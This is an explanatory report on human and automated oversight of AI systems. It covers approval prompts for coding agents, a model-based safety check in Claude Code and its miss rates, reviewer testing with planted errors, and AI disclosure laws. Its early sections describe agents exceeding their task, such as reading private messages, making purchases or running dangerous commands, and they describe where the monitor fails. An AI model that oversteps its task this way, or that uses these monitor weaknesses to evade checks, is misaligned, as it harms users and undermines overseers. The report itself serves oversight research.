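Actively checking an agent's work does not guarantee effective oversight. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected what their agents had produced, but they often missed defects that caused no visible error, because none of their checks could have exposed them. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied considerably. An audit that counts reviewers' clicks or records how confident they are would therefore not show how many defects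 they missed.

### What to ask people about

An agent can ask for approval of its plan instead of each step. This fits the reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for stepping in. The most common were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command. People can also judge whether the recruiter's agent should delete applications far more easily than they can judge a line of code that deletes them.

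An agent can depart from an approved plan, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, whose 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the final result, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A sensible compromise is to approve the plan and have the agent stop before departing from it.

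Another option is to let users set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Some participants decided on every action. For others, a model let 8 harmless actions through and referred the rest. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something:

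| Arrangement | Average prompts per person | Excess actions approved when prompted | Excess actions blocked overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asked about every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model filtered first | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The people who set their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision until the prompt appeared, and then they usually approved the action. They still felt as much in control as the others. Yan can't say why they approved more, because they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask". Some of their approvals may also have been for actions they wanted, rather than failures of oversight. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

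Participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of the excess actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but three features of Yan's prompts probably helped: they described the effect in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. The same participants also mistakenly refused about 6% of the actions the task required.

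If agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, users would see fewer prompts and each one would matter more. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt show whether the user can undo the action and how. In their survey, 77% of respondents already checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. But software must recognise an irreversible action from the command, which is difficult because the same command can be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another.

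Making more actions reversible avoids some of this difficulty. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them all at once. The agent can also see what each command did to the files and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a related arrangement, which rolls back a command when the approver blocks it and tells the agent why.

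Some actions can't be undone. A file system can restore the recruiter's deleted applications, but it can't recall an email to 9,000 applicants or make someone forget a leaked password. Zhong and colleagues therefore still require a prompt for access to sensitive files. Someone also has to do the final review properly, and they may give a list of 400 changed files no more attention than they would have given 400 prompts.

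### Letting a model check first

Claude Code now goes furthest in replacing approval prompts. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project go ahead unchecked. A model reviews riskier actions using the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's justifications. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

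One objection is that a model lacks information about what the user wants. Anthropic tried an early version of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A human approver knows best whether the user has consented. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so human approval sometimes catches what the check would miss.

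The checking model may also share the agent's blind spots, especially when one company builds both. Outside testing helps. Test cases from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, led Anthropic to strengthen the check, and its miss rate on Apollo's cases fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that results on these artificial cases do not show the miss rate in ordinary use.

Automation also lets agents work longer and do more, so a lower miss rate might not mean less harm. In the tester study, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the check let through 116. An agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions to cause as much harm as one whose user clicks through prompts. That margin seems comfortable for a single session, but less so for a company that goes from a few supervised agents to hundreds running overnight.

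Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged reliance on AI erodes the skills that oversight needs, as it may have done for the Polish endoscopists. This is a serious concern for people who read every command, but those who approve hundreds unread get very little practice from the approval prompts and still take the blame for whatever goes wrong.

Whether to replace human approval with the automated check therefore depends mostly on how well people review actions now. Someone who catches more than 83% of the actions that go too far would have done better than the early version of Anthropic's check, and Anthropic says the check is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". But someone who reviews like the average tester would be much safer with it. False alarms hardly affect the choice, because the early version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary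 actions and the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

A model can also filter an agent's actions and leave only the doubtful ones to a person, but Yan's results suggest that this does not make the person more discerning. After the model had removed the harmless actions, participants should have refused seven of the remaining ten prompts, but they approved nearly half of those seven. People overseeing agents would probably do more good by approving plans, deciding on the few irreversible actions and reviewing a record of what the agent did. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept or audited such a record.

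## Testing a review step with planted errors

Anthropic could measure how many dangerous commands its 1,053 testers stopped because it had planted those commands itself. A deployer can test its own reviewers the same way, by adding planted errors (cases with a known wrong output) to their queue and counting how many they correct. Kasneci and Kasneci propose this detection rate and the average review time per case as signs of whether human oversight is real or fictional.

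### Choosing a target

The deployer should decide what counts as success before it sees any results. Otherwise it can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible targets. The human and the AI together should either beat the AI alone or never do worse than the human alone. In their heart-sound experiment, physicians using the AI did not beat the AI alone while it worked well, and they did worse than physicians without it once it was failing.

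If the employer could lawfully let the ranking decide alone, recruiters who use it should have to outperform the ranking itself, because otherwise the employer is paying them to add errors. If a person must decide anyway, the fair comparison is with recruiters who never see the ranking. A hospital that relies on doctors to protect patients from a malfunctioning AI also needs to compare them with doctors working without the AI, because a bad enough AI is easy to outperform.

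### Building the test

The employer starts with past applications for which it knows the right answer. The best planted errors are mistakes the system has made, such as rankings that the employer reversed on appeal or that a data check exposed, because invented mistakes tend to be cruder and easier to spot. For other cases, several experienced recruiters can decide independently without seeing the ranking, and the employer keeps the cases on which they agree. This leaves out the hardest cases, so the test will be somewhat easier than actual reviews. Some questions also have no single right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

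Suppose the employer prepares 60 cases with planted errors and 600 correct cases to measure false overrides. It mixes them with 1,340 live applications, so planted errors make up 3% of the queue. Recruiters should know that the employer runs such tests, but not when or with which files. The software logs each decision, the time it took and the hour of the shift.

The test should not harm any real person. The employer should put fictional names on the test files, block any letters about them and never insert an error into a live application. Similar precautions apply when testing the review of benefit payments or police searches.

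A second recruiter then decides the 660 test cases and a random sample of the live cases without seeing the ranking or the first recruiter's decision. The second recruiter's decisions on the test cases give the error rate of an unaided human, and disagreements between the two recruiters on the live cases can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

### Reading the results

Here is what the employer might find:

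| Test cases | Number | Changed by the reviewer | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All planted errors | 60 | 48 | 80% | 68–88% |
| Wrongful invitations | 30 | 28 | 93% | 79–98% |
| Wrongful rejections | 30 | 20 | 67% | 49–81% |
| Correct outputs | 600 | 12 | 2% | 1.1–3.5% |

The simple margin of error used for group testing is unreliable when the numbers are small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. The intervals above come from Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96:

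**interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)**

A perfect score on 60 planted errors is compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to about 5%. A reviewer who misses 5% of errors still has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60. When a reviewer catches every planted error, dividing 3 by the number planted estimates this upper limit.

If the ranking gets 500 of 10,000 applications wrong, the formula for errors after review gives 290 errors, of which 100 were missed by the recruiter and 190 were introduced by the recruiter. The unfavourable ends of both intervals give about 490 errors, barely fewer than the AI alone, and the favourable ends give about 170. Most of this range comes from uncertainty in the false override rate, so the employer would learn more from adding correct cases to the test than from planting more errors.

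For comparison, suppose the second recruiter, working unaided, gets 15 of the 60 cases with planted errors wrong, and 30 of the 600 cases without them. The test contains a higher share of AI errors than real work does, so the employer has to weight each error rate by how common that kind of case is in real work. This gives an unaided error rate of 0.05 × 25% + 0.95 × 5% = 6%, or 600 errors. On these figures, review meets both targets.

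The recruiter misses a third of the wrongful rejections, a serious weakness that isn't visible in the 80% average. The gap between 93% and 67% is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 30 cases of each type. The employer should also split the results by applicant group and hour of the shift, but it will need more planted errors to find smaller differences. With 20 errors in a group, a detection rate of 80% has a confidence interval of 58% to 92%.

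Results can also differ between groups of reviewers. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) compared 59 new readers of breast-screening images with 726 experienced ones on the same difficult cases. The new readers detected 72% of the cancers and the experienced readers detected 86%. An organisation that tests only its best staff will overestimate how many errors its review step catches.

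### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have long used planted errors to test security officers on a large scale. Threat image projection inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it. The UK version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2023, forbids any advance hint of such an image. The system must show officers afterwards whether they caught or missed the image, and keep each officer's results for at least 12 months. The authorities must check that the images are realistic.

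In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The airport aimed to plant an item in 2.9% of scans. After finding one, the officer had to examine the scan again without it, so that the test did not hide a real weapon in the same bag.

The researchers compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who scored higher on planted images also did better in the covert tests, so planted errors can distinguish better reviewers from worse ones. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. Recruiters' score on an employer's planted errors probably also overestimates how many real errors they catch.

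Judging an individual takes far more planted errors than judging the review step as a whole. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them. They found that it grew with the number of planted images as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has

**new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)**

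About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. By calculation, 200 images would give about 0.82. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 if the score can lead to consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. With only 20 planted errors, an employer may discipline a recruiter for missing 4 when the recruiter was just unlucky.

### Reviewers who recognise the test

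A planted error may be easy to find because it looks artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to judge 600 planted images. The officers found 34% unrealistic. Some weapons appeared to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would leave them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Among weapons projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected into a bag.

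Officers might therefore learn to look for badly placed images instead of weapons. In the hiring test, an old date or an unusual file format could also give away a planted application. The employer can ask recruiters afterwards which files they thought were tests and see whether they guessed better than chance. An outsider can also check the test cases. The contractor QinetiQ reviews the quality of UK airports' planted images for the aviation regulator and the transport ministry, as it describes in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

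Reusing planted items causes a similar problem. Detection of planted images rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but officers may have either improved or come to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The researchers recommend replacing more of them, starting with the easiest, when the average score approaches 90%. An employer would likewise need to find new planted applications for each round.

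Officers also learn from the feedback. According to Buser and colleagues, officers who see threats only as planted images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system says it contains no planted image. Covert tests with real items counter this assumption. Recruiters need feedback too, but the employer could give it at the end of the week so that they can't tell which files in today's queue are tests.

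Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and airports plant images partly to keep officers alert. If the employer's ranking is wrong in 1% of cases, adding 60 planted errors to a queue of 2,000 raises the share of wrong outputs to about 4%, so the recruiter may catch more errors than usual. Limiting planted errors to 0.5% of the queue would avoid most of this effect, but planting 60 would then require 12,000 files, more than the employer receives in a year.

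An employer can accept this effect if it keeps planting errors indefinitely, because the vigilance is then part of the safeguard. If it tests heavily for a month and then stops, claiming the same detection rate for the rest of the year would be misleading.

### Test sets for breast-screening readers

Breast-screening programmes use a simpler method, in which readers know they are taking a test. All UK readers must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that gives them sets of 60 cases twice a year, with far more difficult cancers than they normally see. Ordinary work provides too few cancers to judge a reader quickly. *Look how far we have come*, an article on training for breast-screening readers, reports 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in high-income countries. At that rate, a reader would have to examine 4,000 to 7,500 women to see 60 cancers.

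Scores on the test sets are related to performance on real patients. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their screening results. Readers who found many cancers in practice scored higher on the test than readers who both found few cancers and recalled too many healthy women. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found that those who detected more cancers in the test tended to improve more in practice. But the study was observational, so it doesn't show that taking the test caused the improvement.

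A test set can also target false overrides. In 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set of cases with harmless features for which readers tend to recall women unnecessarily. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) report in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?* that the recall rate fell significantly among 317 readers who also took the regular sets before and after it. A lower recall rate is an improvement only if readers don't miss more cancers, so it should be considered alongside the rate of missed cancers.

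Open tests are a good place to start because they need no deception and no changes to the live system. But they only show what reviewers can do when they are paying attention. A recruiter who takes five minutes over each test case may have 18 seconds for a real one, so an open test can't establish that a review step works. Planted errors show what reviewers do during routine work.

### What to do when review fails

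An open test can help explain why reviewers miss errors. If recruiters catch 85% of errors in an open test but 40% in their ordinary queue, they can recognise the errors, and their working conditions are preventing them from doing so. If they catch 40% in both, extra time alone is unlikely to help much.

If reviewers catch fewer planted errors later in a shift, or when they have less time per file, the employer should give them fewer files. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, quotes an EU rule that airport security officers should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, followed by at least ten minutes without images. An employer could set similar limits or have recruiters read only the applications near the cut-off. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions, so that a growing backlog does not gradually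 reduce the time spent on each case.

Changing the interface makes more sense if reviewers miss errors because the evidence is hard to find. The employer might put the original application beside the score, or show the rejected applicants first. It then has to repeat the test with new cases, because a change such as a more prominent warning could lead recruiters to catch more errors but also to wrongly change more of the correct outputs.

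Many airports also require officers whose scores fall below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they return to the scanner, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues. Retraining can help if a few reviewers do much worse than their colleagues. If all the recruiters miss the same errors, the problem is more likely to be the information they receive.

Sometimes the file doesn't contain the information that would reveal the error. The employer should then move recruiters to appeals, where the applicant can supply the missing information. The employer would also have to stop claiming that a human reviews every decision, and apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. EU law allows such decisions only where an exception to its general ban applies.

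The remaining option is to stop using the system. This is right when its unreviewed errors are too frequent or too serious and no affordable review reduces them enough, especially if nobody can undo the harm. A deployer may be able to stop only some uses. In a diagnostic example by Gaube and colleagues, a hospital committee limits the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it fails and reports the problem to the vendor. Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to decide in advance what level of failure would trigger such restrictions or a full stop. Without these thresholds, a manager who has already paid for the system will be tempted to order another round of training instead.

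A failed test also casts doubt on earlier decisions. If recruiters caught only 40% of planted errors, they probably missed most of the real ones too. The employer should re-examine recent rejections, starting with those that may contain the type of error recruiters missed most often.

### Proof before deployment

Green proposes that agencies show evidence of effective oversight before they adopt an algorithm, which would make such tests a condition of using it. The usual alternative is a checklist. Langer and colleagues suggest questions an auditor might ask under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. An employer could answer yes to both even if the recruiter overseeing the system catches none of its errors.

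Empirical tests avoid this problem, but Langer and colleagues warn that they take considerable money and people who can design studies and interpret the results. Results from one workplace may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. The researchers worry that uncertainty about what the law requires could keep small businesses from using AI at all.

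For the employer with 10,000 applicants, the time a test takes is a weak reason to skip it. At three minutes per file, the 660 test cases take 33 hours of the reviewer's time and another 33 of the second recruiter's. Preparing the cases might take longer. But reading every application takes 500 hours a year, and it would be odd to spend that much time on a safeguard without checking whether it works. The employer can run the test during a trial in which the ranking has no effect on applicants. It should repeat the test a few months later, because recruiters may check less carefully once they trust the system.

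A business with 200 applicants a year and a planting rate of 3% could test its recruiter with only six errors a year. Even if the recruiter caught all six, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%, so the business could not prove much on its own, however diligent it was.

Small organisations could share the work, much as breast-screening readers share test sets. A regulator or trade association could maintain a library of cases for each common use and test recruiters from many businesses together. Providers could pay for this, but they shouldn't choose the cases, since they profit from a good result. Each business would then use a checklist to confirm that its own recruiter has as much time, information and authority as the people in the shared test. Langer and colleagues also favour combining the two methods, using an empirical test when a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

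The burden of proof should also depend on what the organisation claims and how much harm an error can do. A small shop has less to prove about its reviewer if it admits that software sorts its applications and offers every applicant a proper second look, where the law allows this, than if it relies on human review to catch mistakes. A police force that arrests people based on a reviewed match should first have to produce evidence that its reviewers catch errors, however small the force is.

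## Publishing information about a system

An employer that has measured how many errors its recruiters catch can publish the result or keep it private. Publishing has no effect until someone acts on the result, so its value depends on who reads the result and what they can do about it.

### From disclosure to a changed system

Four things have to happen before publication protects anyone. The organisation must disclose the information. The information must be true and in a form people can use. It must reach someone able to act on it, such as a buyer, a journalist or a regulator. Finally, that person's action must make the organisation change the system or stop using it. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances that each step succeeds once the earlier ones have,

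**chance of a change = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄**

If each of the four steps has a 70% chance of success, only 24% of cases end in a change. Improving one step also achieves little if another almost always fails. For example, an excellent audit has little effect if nobody finds the web page it is on.

Much of this thinking comes from *Full Disclosure* (2007), in which Fung, Graham and Weil compared disclosure policies in fields such as car safety, pollution and food. They concluded that disclosure works when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and the disclosing organisation notices and responds when their behaviour changes. The standard example is Los Angeles, where restaurants have displayed a hygiene grade since 1998. Diners see the grade while choosing where to eat, and a restaurant with a C can expect to lose customers.

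Even there, the evidence for the last step is weaker than it once seemed. Jin and Leslie (2003) credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, and that admissions then also fell in neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading.

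Job applicants are less able than diners to act on published information. They can't easily compare employers' software before applying, and many can't afford to turn down a vacancy because the published figures are bad. "Seeing without knowing" (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) criticises the assumption that seeing inside a system gives people control over it. One of the ten limits of transparency it lists is that disclosure changes little if nobody has the power to respond to it. It also warns that an organisation can hide important information by publishing too much.

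### Who published under New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 relies almost entirely on publication. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion has had to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and sex that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

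For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a determined job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. They identified 18 employers with an audit and 13 with a notice to candidates, including a few documents found by other means.

The other 373 employers may or may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Each employer judges for itself whether this applies, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered enquiries from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking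 the law from one that has no tool that the law covers. As under the UK's data protection law, an employer can avoid duties by claiming that its recruiters really make the decisions.

Employers that do have an audit also have a reason to hide a bad one. Fines can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing a low ratio could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. If an employer puts the chance of a full year's fine at 1%, its expected fine for not publishing is $5,475.

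Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues read were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

In a later search, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, because the 53% is a share of audits rather than of ratios. If low ratios occurred at random at the earlier rate, an audit with 30 ratios would contain at least one about half the time. Neither figure describes the tools in use across the city, because Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

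### What the published audits leave out

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose that a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and that another *x* applicants gave no information. If all of those *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

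***s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)**

In the example with 40 of 100 women selected, 25 applicants of unknown sex mean that the women's rate could be anywhere from 32% to 52%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04. By this method, which deliberately assumes the extreme case, 70% of the ratios in the audits could actually be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

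The calculation that Local Law 144 requires can also miss a disparity at the employer's actual cutoff. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer invites only the top 1,000 applicants, and 600 of them are men, the selection rates are 12% for men and 8% for women, and the ratio is 0.67.

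An employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, because employers may pool their data with that of others who use the same tool. If there is too little historical data, the auditor may use test data, which in at least one case consisted of applicant scores from a random number generator. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect.

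Changes over time are also hard to follow. Employers or auditors often posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous one. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023.

### An enforcer that checked the employers who had published

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to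 the employer. They work for DCI, a firm that carries out bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The way the department chose the companies was an even larger weakness. It took them from lists of companies with published audits, which researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. An employer that had published nothing would not have been on those lists, so it was less likely to be reviewed than one that had published a flawed audit.

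In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that her department's staff were not experts in AI or discrimination, that the previous administration had given them no new resources for the law, and that few people had complained. The first two points are fair, but the small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most test complaints were misrouted and applicants seldom know they have grounds to complain.

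The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It has promised to route complaints properly and to review audits more thoroughly. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to investigate why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. The improvements will therefore mostly affect employers that publish.

Other American states have chosen different rules. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 but no bias audits, though a court may take an employer's testing into account in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. A figure showing such an effect therefore has a legal consequence in Illinois, which it does not under Local Law 144,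 but an applicant still has to obtain it.

### Registers of government algorithms

A public register puts entries in one place, so nobody has to search hundreds of websites. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for describing how and why they use an algorithmic tool. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's website favourable to the scheme, counts 125 published records. By the end of 2025, government departments had met a target to publish records for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments or any tools the departments had failed to identify.

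The Dutch register is much larger. It opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms and had 291 by February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* ("Most municipalities publish no high-risk algorithms", 2024). The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 algorithms from 513 affiliated organisations as of 5 June 2026. Only 41 are high-risk AI systems, 653 are "impactful" algorithms, and the rest, more than half, are classed as "other".

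On the same date, Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, while about 140 of the country's 342 municipalities had published none. A small municipality may have nothing to register, or it may not have reported what it uses, and the register alone can't show which. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government organisations directly about their AI systems and counted 433, only about 5% of which were in the register.

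Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) called the promise of a complete register by 2025 unachievable. The campaign group blames authorities that see transparency as a risk and often know too little about their own algorithms. After pressure from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The justice and migration ministries told the Tweede Kamer they had 32 algorithms and AI systems to publish. They may withhold details in exceptional cases, for example to protect criminal investigations, and must then keep an internal record.

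That exception is reasonable, but it applies to systems that can seriously harm people. An outside body with security clearance would need to read the internal record, because otherwise only the organisation that wants to keep a system secret would judge whether the secrecy is justified.

Other governments have similar gaps. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. Australian government bodies must publish a statement on their use of AI, but researchers found many of them hard to locate or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

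A register entry can still be useful, because a journalist or councillor can't ask for a system's error rates without knowing that the system exists. But the number of entries measures only disclosure, the first step towards protection. To find out whether its register protects anyone, a government would have to count the questions, complaints and corrections that the entries led to.

### Documents about general-purpose models

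Deployers increasingly build their systems on a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and depend on its developer for information about it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators. These cover the model itself, what goes into it (such as data and computing power), and what happens after release. A developer gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

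*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The drop in 2025 is hard to interpret because that edition introduced new indicators, for example on how developers acquire data, and scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Part of the earlier rise may also have come from a change in method, since in 2024 the researchers invited developers to submit information instead of relying only on what they could find. Scores within a single year are more informative. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

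Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five large companies that belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking can get the lowest-scoring companies to improve without giving the most important ones a reason to go further. Some companies do respond. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

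Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher on the index, so it partly measures effort put into reporting. A high score doesn't show that a model is safe or fair, because a developer can fully document a model that performs badly. For an employer choosing a model, the gaps in disclosure matter more than the total score. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use the models after release, so the employer would learn little about how a model performs for organisations like its own.

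### Gender Shades and the companies it named

One published audit was followed by quick changes in the products it tested. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a person's sex from a photograph. It used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and grouped the results by sex and skin tone. The software was least accurate for women with darker skin. The researchers sent the results to the companies before publishing them with the companies' names.

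Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the first audit had not covered:

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

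All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. The two that nobody had named, Amazon and Kairos, did worse than any of them. This suggests that publicity caused the improvement, but doesn't prove it, because there are no earlier figures for those two. The named companies might also have tuned their software to this kind of picture. IBM's own test put its new error rate at about 3.5%, a fifth of what the outside researchers measured, partly because IBM counted only guesses in which the software was very confident.

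The audit had advantages that a hiring audit lacks. Anyone could buy access to the software and test it without the company's permission. Nobody disputed the right answers, the companies competed for the same customers, and better training data could fix much of the problem. An outsider auditing hiring can't send an employer 10,000 realistic applications, and wouldn't know which deserved an interview.

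Later audits have a more mixed record. Amazon disputed the findings about its software. It stopped selling face recognition to American police in June 2020, but this was during nationwide protests against police violence, so the decision can't be attributed to the audit alone. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed AI audits more widely and found that only some led to accountability. Greater accuracy also didn't settle whether software should guess people's sex from their faces at all. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature.

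### Gaming, trade secrets and selective disclosure

Organisations often object that publication lets people game a system. If the employer reveals that its ranking rewards the phrase "project management", applicants will add it whether or not they have managed a project. This is a good reason to keep exact weights private, but not to hide error rates, since knowing that the ranking misjudges 5% of people doesn't help an applicant game it. The employer should want applicants to know about criteria that are genuine qualifications, such as a required licence. If a well-chosen phrase can fool the ranking, the provider should fix that fault, because some applicants will discover it anyway.

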